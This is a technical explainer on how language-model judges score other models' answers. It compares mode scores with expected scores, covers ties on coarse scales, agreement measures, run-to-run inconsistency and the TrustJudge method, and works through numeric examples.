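# Discrete and continuous scoring by language-model judges

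## How a language model scores another model's answer

A language-model judge, or autorater, is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. A user gives it a question, one or more answers from other models and a description of a good answer, and the judge writes a rating such as "4" or a verdict such as "A". The rating is normally one token, the unit of text (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) that a language model produces at each step. This scoring is discrete because the judge must choose from a short list of ratings. But the judge computes a probability for each rating before it writes one, and a user can combine these probabilities into a continuous score that falls between the listed ratings, such as 4.25. Researchers have also trained judges with such in-between scores in mind. Experiments are needed to tell whether either method brings judges' scores closer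 to those of human raters.

Zheng and colleagues coined the name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) in 2023 and found that GPT-4 agreed with human judgments more than 80% of the time, according to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026). Before then, people did most of the grading, with some help from automatic metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text. Kim, Shin and colleagues argue in *Prometheus* (2023) that such metrics cannot match the depth of human evaluation.

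### Uses and extent

The simplest use of a judge is evaluation, in which a developer runs a model on a few thousand questions and has the judge mark the answers, often using a rubric that lists the criteria and describes what each score means. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three fast commercial models make 5,003 such judgments, each on one submission and one criterion, at a cost of roughly 2 to 20 dollars per model. Judges are now also used to evaluate agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), companies that deploy agents have a judge read the transcript and label it a success or failure when no automatic test exists. Some newer judges, surveyed in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), run their own checks before giving a verdict.

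A judge can also be used to select answers. In best-of-n selection, a system samples several answers to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studies this use and breaks ties at random, since a system can do little else when the two best answers have the same score. A judge can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards outputs that score well. If two answers have equal scores, the reward provides no basis for favouring either. Rao and Callison-Burch list both training rewards and benchmarks as current uses of rubric judges, and *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls judges a cornerstone of developing safer systems, particularly through this kind of training.

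There are few hard figures on how many organisations use judges. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Among the 31 who described how they evaluate an agent in production or in a pilot, 52% used a judge and 74% relied on people to check the outputs. The sample is small and probably leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, so the percentages are at best a rough guide. In the accompanying interviews, which may be more informative, every team that used a judge also used human review. Experts checked the responses in which the judge had little confidence and a random share of the confident ones.

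By November 2025 the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, held 650 papers whose titles or abstracts matched search terms for both language models and judging. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) report in *LLJ Cards* that language-model judges have since spread well beyond computer science into the social sciences. Google has issued guidance on auditing them, and Lagonsin (2026) notes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that many organisations now use judges in place of human reviewers or alongside them.

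### From the prompt to the score

In pointwise judging, the judge rates one answer alone. The prompt for Prometheus, an open judge that Kim and colleagues built in 2023, has four parts: an instruction, the answer to it, a rubric that describes the quality being judged and what each score from 1 to 5 means, and a reference answer that would deserve a 5. Prometheus writes feedback, then a fixed marker phrase, then an integer score.

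In pairwise judging, the judge chooses between two answers. *MallowsPO* (2024) uses a pairwise prompt from the fastchat software package. The prompt asks GPT-4 for a short explanation, followed by one of three letters, one for each answer and one for a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, but the software still runs every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. Position bias is a change of verdict caused only by the order of the answers in the prompt.

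What happens next is the same in both settings. At each step a language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. When the token due is the rating, only a handful of candidates matter. These are the score tokens. Write z(k) for the logit of the token "k". On a scale from 1 to 5, the probability of score k is

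p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + exp(z(3)) + exp(z(4)) + exp(z(5))]

and the five values p(1) to p(5) make up the score distribution. If the judge has written an explanation first, the distribution depends on that explanation as well as on the prompt, and a different explanation of the same answer might have led to a different distribution.

The system then emits one token. Under greedy decoding, it takes the most probable one, which is the mode score, and discards the other probabilities. Under sampling, it draws a token at random from the distribution, which a setting called temperature has first sharpened or flattened. At temperature 0, sampling reduces to greedy decoding. Not every model lets users set the temperature. Rao and Callison-Burch ran two of their three fast judges at temperature 0, but the third, GPT-5.6 Luna, allows only 1.0.

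### Two answers with the same mode score

Suppose a judge rates two answers, A and B, on a scale from 1 to 5 and arrives at these distributions.

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Mode score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.60 |

Greedy decoding gives both answers a 4. Yet most of the remaining probability for A lies on 5, and most of the remaining probability for B lies on 3. The expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the judge's probability for each, keeps that difference:

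A: 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.25

B: 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.60

Sampling would also recover some of the difference, but with a good deal of noise. If the judge draws one score for each answer independently, A scores higher in about 56% of cases and B in about 9%, with a tie in the rest. Averaging over many draws would bring the two results closer to 4.25 and 3.60. So when the judge writes no explanation first, a single call gives the expected score, which is the average a user would get by asking the same question a very large number of times.

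Rounding the expected level can remove this advantage. Besides ordinary judges, Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which write no text and return only probabilities over the permitted answers. One of the settings in that test computes the expected level and then rounds it to the nearest whole level, which would give both A and B a 4.

### Training judges on discrete labels

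A general-purpose model can judge from a prompt alone, but developers who want a cheaper or more specialised judge fine-tune one, training an existing model further on examples of judging. Kim and colleagues made Prometheus this way from Llama-2-Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Their training set has 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 instructions and 100,000 answers with feedback, nearly all written by GPT-4. Every answer has an integer score from 1 to 5, with 20,000 answers at each score. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write an answer that would earn a given score, rather than to grade finished answers, so the labels come from a model and are whole numbers by design.

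*JudgeLM* (2023) similarly trained judges of 7 to 33 billion parameters on GPT-4's judgments. Their reported agreement of over 90% is with GPT-4, so it is weak evidence that they agree with people. PandaLM, from the same year, was trained to compare pairs of answers.

In this kind of training, the rating is one more token to predict. Cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token, and training lowers it by moving probability onto that token. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names Prometheus and its successor as examples of this standard practice. If the correct score is 4 for both distributions above, the loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60, for both A and B, because it doesn't depend on where the other 45% of the probability lies. Zhang and colleagues object to this property when the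 tokens are numbers. Pairwise labels also lose information when they record only the majority's choice, because the label is the same whether the raters were unanimous or nearly evenly split.

### Where continuity can enter

"Continuous scoring" can mean a change to the readout, the training loss or the target label, and a judge may have any one of these changes without the others.

The readout is the rule that turns a judge's internal probabilities or activations into the reported score, and it can be changed without changing the judge. For example, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate the alignment and coherency of model responses from 0 to 100, and reports the expected score instead of the emitted number. If the judge puts 60% of its probability on "30" and 40% on "40", the expected score is 34. Computing it requires only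 access to the token probabilities.

A change in the training loss alters the judge. Regression-aware training penalises the squared distance between the judge's expected score and the target:

loss = (expected score − target)²

With a target of 4, the squared error is 0.0625 for A's distribution and 0.16 for B's, while the cross-entropy loss is the same for both. The targets can still be whole numbers. The two losses can also be combined, and Zhang and colleagues add the squared error to a cross-entropy term in their objective.

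The target label can be continuous even when the readout and the loss are conventional. Li and colleagues train judges to predict the preference distribution, the share of a population of raters who would prefer each of two answers. If seven out of ten raters prefer answer B, a judge trained on majority labels learns "B", while a probabilistic judge learns 0.7. Li and colleagues estimate this share by averaging several votes on the same pair. In their main experiments, the votes came from another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which played a range of personas. Their judge writes the probability as ordinary text, and the supervised version of the method uses plain cross-entropy loss.

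A judge that can answer with any whole number from 0 to 100 still reports a single choice, and it may leave most of the range unused. When Landesberg gave GPT-5 that scale, it used only about 20 distinct values and gave equal scores in roughly two thirds of comparisons between similar candidates. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, widened a scale from 9 points to 99 and compared how often the mode scores tied. Ties fell from 35% of comparisons to 24% for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, but rose slightly for GPT-4o, from 17% to 20%. A longer scale can therefore reduce ties for some judges, but greedy decoding still discards the rest of the distribution.

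### Measures of agreement

Researchers test a judge by comparing its output with reference labels, which are the ratings or preferences that human raters, or sometimes another model, gave to the same answers. Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which the judge's output matches the label. To calculate it, researchers must decide how to count ties. Wang and colleagues test judges on pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and give one point for choosing that answer, half a point for a tie and nothing for choosing the other answer.

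Percentage agreement can make a lenient judge look more accurate than it is. If human raters accept 90 answers out of 100, a judge that accepts all of them reaches 90% agreement but catches no errors. The Google guidance that Lagonsin describes therefore recommends measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance, of which Cohen's kappa is the usual one.

For scores on a scale, most studies report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores and the reference labels follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, so a judge that marks every answer exactly one point too low has a perfect Pearson correlation and zero percentage agreement. The same judge can therefore look good or poor depending on which measure a study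 reports. Judges do tend to mark low. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with human raters on seven collections of graded criteria, and on six of them Jev and all three of the fast language-model judges gave lower average scores than the raters.

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of scores, so only the order of the answers matters. Kendall correlation takes the number of answer pairs that the judge and the labels put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tied pairs count towards neither number, which pulls the coefficient towards zero. Landesberg uses a variant called tau-b, which partly corrects for this by shrinking the divisor. None of these coefficients measures calibration, the match between a judge's stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

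## Coarse scales, ties and lost distinctions

A judge's reported scores show which of two answers it rates higher only if the two scores differ. Score resolution is how small a difference in quality the reported scores can show. When resolution is low, many answers of different quality get the same score.

### Few scores, or few scores in use

Low resolution has two causes. The scale may offer few scores, as a pass/fail verdict does, or the judge may use only some of the scores on offer. A small calculation helps to keep these apart. If a judge gives score k to a share q(k) of all answers, two answers drawn at random tie with probability

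q(1)² + q(2)² + q(3)² + ...

with one term for each score on the scale. A judge that uses all five scores of a 1–5 scale equally often ties 20% of such pairs. A judge on a 1–10 scale that gives only 7, 8 and 9, again equally often, ties 33% of them, although its scale has twice as many scores. Ties are probably more common still in practice, because developers usually compare answers to the same question, and those tend to be similar in quality.

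Pass/fail verdicts offer the fewest scores of any scale, and they are least informative when nearly every answer falls on the same side. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, met this problem with an agent that writes proofs for research-level mathematics. To learn which parts of the agent mattered, they weakened one part at a time and ran every version on the same 30 problems. They report that pass/fail verdicts saturated, since most of the weakened versions simply failed and the verdicts could not show which had come closer to a proof. (If 5% of proofs pass, two proofs drawn at random get the same verdict about 90% of the time.)

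Zhao and colleagues therefore had three models score each proof with a whole number from 0 to 10, and averaged the scores. Under the rubric, a sound strategy with a crucial step unproved gets 3 or 4, and a complete proof with minor faults gets 7 or 8. The full agent averaged 8.5. A version that kept no record of its work between rounds averaged 2.6, and one that received the whole record in every request averaged 3.4. The paper describes the score as continuous, though for a single proof it moves in steps of one third. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8, which is also one of the three judges.

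Pass/fail still worked for comparing two strong versions. Mathematicians who did not know which version wrote each proof passed 25 of 30 from the full agent and 16 of 30 from a version with a summarised memory. Passes and failures were both common, so the two versions' results could differ.

A judge can also leave most of the scale it is given unused. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to score its own answers with one number between 0 and 5, without restricting it to whole numbers. It gave exactly 5 to 78.9% of the 2,284 answers, so two drawn at random would both have the top score about 62% of the time. Some of these ties are appropriate, because many of the answers were correct solutions to mathematics problems. But scores were also high on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts where quality is a matter of degree. The average there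 was 97.4% of the maximum, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of those answers were equally good.

### Compression near the top of the scale

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) ran a diagnostic experiment to see how many real differences this clustering hides. They used 5,000 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so the results measure agreement with another model, not with people. Twelve judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including three built for judging, rated each answer alone and without a reference answer, once on a 1–5 scale and once on a 1–10 scale.

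The scores clustered near the top. On the 1–10 scale, preferred answers often averaged above 8, and rejected answers averaged only slightly lower. Two of the larger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges give high scores by default because most answers look good in isolation.

They then compared the two scores in each pair. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher score. Lenient agreement also counts ties as correct, so the difference between the two is the share of ties, and 100% minus lenient agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the rejected answer higher. The last column below gives ties half credit, which is the accuracy a user would get on average by breaking ties with a coin toss. The table shows the judge that improved most, the judge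 with the most ties on the 1–5 scale, and the average of all twelve judges.

| Judge | Scale | Strict | Lenient | Ties | Wrong order | Ties at half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 68.1% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |
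| Average of 12 judges | 1–5 | 33.8% | 87.0% | 53.2% | 13.0% | 60.4% |
| Average of 12 judges | 1–10 | 43.2% | 78.8% | 35.6% | 21.2% | 61.0% |

On the 1–5 scale, the average judge tied more than half of the pairs. The longer scale removed about a third of those ties. For all twelve judges, strict agreement rose and lenient agreement fell, which means that the judges put some of the formerly tied pairs in the wrong order.

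Doubling the number of possible scores raised the average judge's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points in the half-credit column, and five of the twelve judges did slightly worse. That column counts each tie as half correct, the average result of a coin toss. The small gain is clearest in InternLM2.5. Its ties fell by half, but the newly separated pairs divided almost equally between right and wrong. Llama 70B did better. Its ties fell by 15.4 points, of which 11.1 went to the right order and 4.3 to the wrong one. Llama 70B seems to have detected differences that the 1–5 scale was too coarse to record, while InternLM2.5 mostly does not seem to have. Chance also plays a part, because the judges' scores were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and random variation separates more pairs on a finer scale.

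### Distinctions that the mode score discards

As the example of answers A and B showed, two answers can tie on the mode score although the judge assessed them differently. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, state the general point as a theorem. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, which is zero when all the probability lies on one score. The theorem has two parts:

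- There are pairs of score distributions with different entropies and the same mode score.
- The distributions that prove this have different expected scores.

The proof constructs such a pair. Take a score m and another score a, put probability ε on a and the rest on m, and keep ε below one half. The mode score is then m for every such ε, while the expected score is

m × (1 − ε) + a × ε = m + ε × (a − m)

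which changes whenever ε does. Let m be 4 and a be 5. With ε = 0.1 the expected score is 4.1 and the entropy is 0.47 bits. With ε = 0.4 they are 4.4 and 0.97 bits. Greedy decoding reports a 4 in both cases.

Wang and colleagues report that a judge scoring a travel post about Hawaii put 62% probability on a score of 3, 38% on 4 and almost none on other scores. The mode score is 3 and the expected score is 3.38. The mode score can hide a difference between two answers, but it can also exaggerate one. If the judge puts 51% on 4 and 49% on 3 for one answer, and 49% on 4 and 51% on 3 for another, the mode scores differ by one point and the expected scores by 0.02.

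Wang and colleagues also write that their average-based score "preserves the full entropy" of the judge's assessment, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. Suppose the judge is certain that one answer deserves a 4, and is evenly split between 3 and 5 for another. Both expected scores are 4, but the first distribution has zero entropy and the second has one bit. The mode score would separate the answers here, because greedy decoding gives the second a 3 or a 5. The average loses information because a distribution over five scores has four free values and the expected score is a single number, so every average strictly between 1 and 5 corresponds to infinitely many distributions.

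The loss may not matter to someone who ranks systems by their average quality. But someone who sends doubtful cases to human reviewers needs to know that the judge was uncertain about only the second answer. Recording the standard deviation as well, which is 0 for the first answer and 1 for the second, would preserve this information.

The theorem also does not establish whether a difference in expected scores is correct. An answer with an expected score of 4.4 has a different score distribution from one with 4.1, but finding out whether it is better requires a comparison with human raters.

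### Longer and shifted scales

Results so far are mixed for what looks like the simplest remedy, giving the judge more scores to choose from. Landesberg and, separately, Wang, Zhang and Choi tested long scales and still found many ties. But Wang and colleagues found that a judge's scores contradict its own pairwise choices less often on a 100-point scale than on a 5-point scale.

None of these tests asks whether people would agree with the scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, did ask. Twelve graduate students and six judges, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, rated the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks. For each scale, the researchers averaged the students' scores for an item, averaged the judges' scores for it, and compared the two columns with the intraclass correlation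 coefficient (ICC). For two columns and n items it is

ICC = (M_items − M_error) / [M_items + M_error + (2/n) × (M_raters − M_error)]

Here M_items measures how much the items differ, M_raters measures how far apart the two columns' averages are, and M_error measures the remaining variation. The coefficient is 1 when the columns are identical. Unlike Pearson correlation, it falls when one column is higher than the other throughout, because this raises M_raters.

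| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

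Li and colleagues conclude that judges agree with people best on the 0–5 scale. The average distance between the judges' and people's scores ranks the scales in the same order, at 11.1% of the range on 0–5, 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10. But the lead over 0–100 is narrow, and each benchmark contributes only 25 items. The best scale was 0–100 for sentence similarity and 0–10 for open-ended questions. The best scale also varied by judge. Mistral-7B agreed best with the student raters on 0–100, and GPT-4o did about equally well on 0–5 and 0–100.

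The students' own ratings account for some of the dip at 0–10. The six men agreed with one another less on that scale (ICC 0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), while agreement among the six women hardly changed. Agreement with the judges fell much further for the men (from 0.839 to 0.751) than for the women (from 0.831 to 0.805).

A more basic limitation is that Li and colleagues let everyone give fractional scores on every scale. A rater on 0–5 could write 3.7, so the shorter scale did not force anyone to score more coarsely. The experiment therefore compares numeric ranges and cannot show that six possible scores are better than 101.

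Kim and colleagues studied ranges more broadly, without human ratings. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini scored its own answers on thirteen ranges, including 0–5, 0–10, 0–100, 0–1000 and unusual ones such as 0.74–1.48. The prompt was otherwise the same and again did not require whole numbers. They converted every score to a percentage of its range and counted the answers whose score differed by more than 10 percentage points from their score on 0–5.

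The choice among ordinary ranges also affected scores. Moving from 0–5 to 0–100 lowered the average on Arena-Hard from 97.4 to 93.3 and raised it on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 86.5 to 87.8. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, the same change shifted 24.2% of scores by more than 10 points, compared with only 5.0% on MATH-500. Averaged over all the alternative ranges, shifts of this size affected 19.9% of scores on four benchmarks that call for a qualitative judgment and 11.8% on four where the answer is verifiably right or wrong. The judges in Li and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern. When a judge rated the same items on all three scales, the average ICC between its scores was 0.958 for moral choices and 0.740 for open-ended questions.

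The largest shifts came from ranges with awkward endpoints. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 58.5% of the time, apparently because it tends to give round numbers. A 7.0 is only 80% of the way up that range, whereas its most common score on 0–5 was the maximum. As a result, an average of 81.5% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on 0–100. An instruction to give the maximum to a perfect answer reduced the share of scores that shifted relative to 0–5 from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. Kim and colleagues also compared 17 judges on 0–5 and 0.74–1.48, using science and mathematics questions. Changing the range moved 5.3% of scores by more than 10 points for Qwen3.7-Plus and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

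Yet when Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score eight models' answers to MATH-500 and Arena-Hard on six of the ranges, the models' order on each benchmark was the same for all six. This held even though their average score on Arena-Hard was 9.8 points lower on 0.74–1.48 than on 0–5. The test was fairly easy, because the models ranged from 42.3 to 96.4 on Arena-Hard and each average covered 500 answers. It does not establish that two answers to the same prompt would also keep their order.

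### Better separation with worse agreement

The two studies are compatible if we distinguish the level of the scores from their order. The ICC is higher when a judge gives the same numbers as people, while a ranking depends only on which number is larger. A change of scale can therefore improve the order of a judge's scores while making their level agree less with human scores. Suppose human raters give four answers the average scores below, and a judge rates the same answers in whole numbers, first from 0 to 5 and then from 0 to 10.

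| Answer | Human average, 0–5 | Judge on 0–5 | Judge on 0–10 | Judge on 0–10, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4.6 | 5 | 8 | 4.0 |
| X | 4.2 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Y | 3.8 | 4 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Z | 3.4 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |

On the 0–5 scale, the judge gives X and Y the same score, but its scores differ from the human averages by a mean of only 0.3 points, and the ICC is 0.89. On the 0–10 scale, it ranks all four answers in the same order as the raters do, but it also scores more strictly, so the mean difference rises to 0.75 points and the ICC falls to 0.54. In this example, the 0–10 scale is better for picking the best answer, and the 0–5 scale is better for matching human scores.

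A longer scale can also make the ordering less accurate. If the judge cannot reliably rank two answers, extra scores replace a tie with a guess. This appears to have happened with InternLM2.5, which ordered 14.1% of pairs wrongly on a five-score scale and 31.9% on a ten-score scale. If a study reported only the number of ties, this change would look like an improvement.

Changes in level do the most harm when a system uses a fixed cut-off. Suppose a system accepts only answers that score more than 80% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. GPT-5-mini's most frequent score on the 0–5 scale passes easily. Its most frequent score on the 6.2–7.2 scale is 7.0, which is exactly at the cut-off, so the system rejects every answer that receives it.

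## Inconsistent verdicts from the same judge

A judge's score can change when the scale changes, but also when the same prompt is run again. For example, a judge may give an answer 4 on one run and 5 on the next, which is called repeated-run variation. In a score–comparison conflict, the judge rates answer X above answer Y when it sees each alone, but chooses Y when it sees them together. A judge's preferences can also be non-transitive. If it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no ranking of the three answers matches its verdicts. Greedy decoding is the usual remedy for repeated-run variation, but it does not prevent the other two inconsistencies.

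### Different scores on repeated runs

Repeated-run variation follows directly from sampling. If a judge samples twice from the score distribution of answer A in the earlier example, the two scores match with probability

0.10² + 0.55² + 0.35² = 0.435

so they differ more often than not. If the judge writes an explanation first, a new explanation on each run adds further variation.

Girrbach and colleagues measured this variation in the diagnostic experiment on ties. Each of their twelve judges scored every answer ten times, and the researchers counted how often a single score matched the most frequent of the ten. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 70B, matched it 70–80% of the time, while Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B matched it only 40–50% of the time. These figures slightly overstate consistency, because each score helps determine the most frequent score it is compared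 with. Even a one-point deviation matters, because the average scores of preferred and rejected answers were close.

How much a judge's verdicts vary depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over three runs on MT-Bench's open-ended questions, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On SummaC, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their sources, Qwen 3's alpha was close to 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement.

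Pairwise verdicts vary too. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict, but the average was only 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so ordinary comparisons are probably steadier. The order of the answers also changed at random between trials, so some of the variation may be position bias.

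In the same experiment, the judges also scored each answer alone from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Single scores therefore don't reliably show which of two such answers the judge would score higher on average.

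Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs reduces this noise but requires more runs. A single pairwise verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and the majority of 11 verdicts matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 unsteady questions, reaching even 90% took 15 runs. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may differ from the one people would give.

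### Why greedy decoding does not fix the error

Greedy decoding reports the mode every time, but the mode may be far from the rating people would give. Suppose human raters give an average of 3.3 to answer B from the earlier example, whose most likely scores were 3 and 4.

| Readout | Reported score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled score | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0.53 |
| Mode score | always 4 | 0.49 |
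| Expected score | always 3.60 | 0.09 |

The squared error of a sampled score is the variance of the distribution, 0.44, plus the squared distance between the expected score and the human average, 0.09. Greedy decoding removes the variance, but it reports the mode, 4, rather than scores centred on 3.60, which adds almost as much error as it removes. Whether the mode or the expected score is closer to the human average depends on the answer, and the mode would have been closer here if the raters had averaged 3.9. Which does better across many answers has to be tested, and Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the mean outperformed the mode in pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging.

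A temperature of 0 does not remove all variation. In Yagubyan's test, it cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and for one question the share was still 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model. Position bias is another possible cause, because a judge that always chose the answer shown first would split its verdicts evenly if the order of the answers still changed at random, as in the main experiment.

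Even at a fixed temperature, a judge's verdict can change when the prompt is reworded. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and tried both on ten questions with each of two judges. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 cases.

### Scores that contradict choices

A judge that rates X at 4 and Y at 3 may still choose Y in a direct comparison. For example, it may detect that X leaves out a step only when it compares the two. The conflict shows that at least one verdict is an unreliable guide to quality, but it does not show which.

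Yagubyan's judges often chose a winner between answers to which they gave nearly equal average scores. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate a difference that is weak or absent. Another possible explanation is that comparing two answers is more sensitive than scoring them separately, especially when both already average more than 9 out of 10. Yagubyan's significance test does not rule this out because it pools all 29 questions, so differences favouring one model on some questions can cancel differences favouring the other on the rest. Human preferences for the same pairs would help to decide between the two explanations, but the study did not collect them.

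*TrustJudge*, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, defines a conflict ratio to measure these contradictions. It is the share of answer pairs for which the order of the two scores does not match the pairwise verdict:

| | Judge chooses X | Judge declares a tie | Judge chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X has the higher score | consistent | conflict | conflict |
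| The scores are equal | conflict | consistent | conflict |
| Y has the higher score | conflict | conflict | consistent |

The ratio gives a complete reversal and a tie the same weight. If both answers score 4 and the judge then chooses X, the pair counts as a conflict, although a coarse score and a finer comparison could easily differ in this way without contradicting each other.

### Cycles and contradictory ties

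Many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed baseline model and infer the ranking from the results. If a judge prefers X to the baseline and the baseline to Y, the benchmark places X above Y without comparing them. The inference fails if the judge would choose Y over X. Xu, Ruis and colleagues, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges have such non-transitive preferences on AlpacaEval, which uses a fixed baseline, and that these preferences make its rankings less stable.

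Wang and colleagues count two kinds of violation. A circular violation occurs when the judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z but does not prefer X to Z. A tie contradiction occurs when X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X and Z do not tie. The non-transitivity ratio is the share of sets of k answers that contain at least one violation. This ratio tends to rise with k because larger sets contain more triples. A set of four answers contains four triples, and a set of five contains ten. If the triples were independent, a ratio of 15.22% for sets of five would correspond to violations in only about 1.6% of triples.

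Tie contradictions made up 84.6% of the violations for Llama-3.1-8B and 89.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. A judge can produce them even if its only mistake is failing to detect small differences. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8, and a judge declares a tie whenever the difference is 0.3 or less. The best answer ties with the middle one, and the middle one ties with the worst, but the best beats the worst. Cycles are harder to explain this way, but they are a small minority of the violations.

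### The TrustJudge method

TrustJudge has the judge give pointwise scores on a 100-point scale and reports a version of the expected score, converted to the original five-point range. These changes are meant to retain the distinctions that the mode score discards. However, the prompt requires an explanation before the score, so the result can still vary between runs.

For pairwise verdicts, TrustJudge has the judge compare the answers in both orders and adds the probabilities for each outcome. Suppose the judge favours whichever answer comes first:

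| | X preferred | Tie | Y preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shown first | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Y shown first | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The usual procedure, which Wang and colleagues use as their baseline, takes only the verdict from each order. Here the judge chooses X and then Y, so the procedure records a tie. But the sums favour Y, because the judge preferred Y more strongly when Y came first than it preferred X when X came first. Swapping the labels cannot change this outcome, since the calculation already includes both orders.

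The paper also offers a version based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. This version keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity. Wang and colleagues prove that using perplexity can yield a more certain verdict than an evenly divided judge would give, but so can a coin toss, and the proof does not cover whether the verdict is correct.

Qian, Sun and colleagues report in *Who can we trust?* that judges' comparison probabilities can be inconsistent, which makes rankings based directly on them less effective.

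### Results and ablation

The test questions come from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and the answers come from models ranging from GPT-4o to the much weaker Alpaca-13B. An appendix describes 120 questions with ten answers each. The test of conflicts uses 10,800 pairs. People reviewed the reference labels, which are spread evenly over the five scores. Wang and colleagues tested both the plain five-point score and a score in the style of G-Eval, an earlier method that also uses the expected score.

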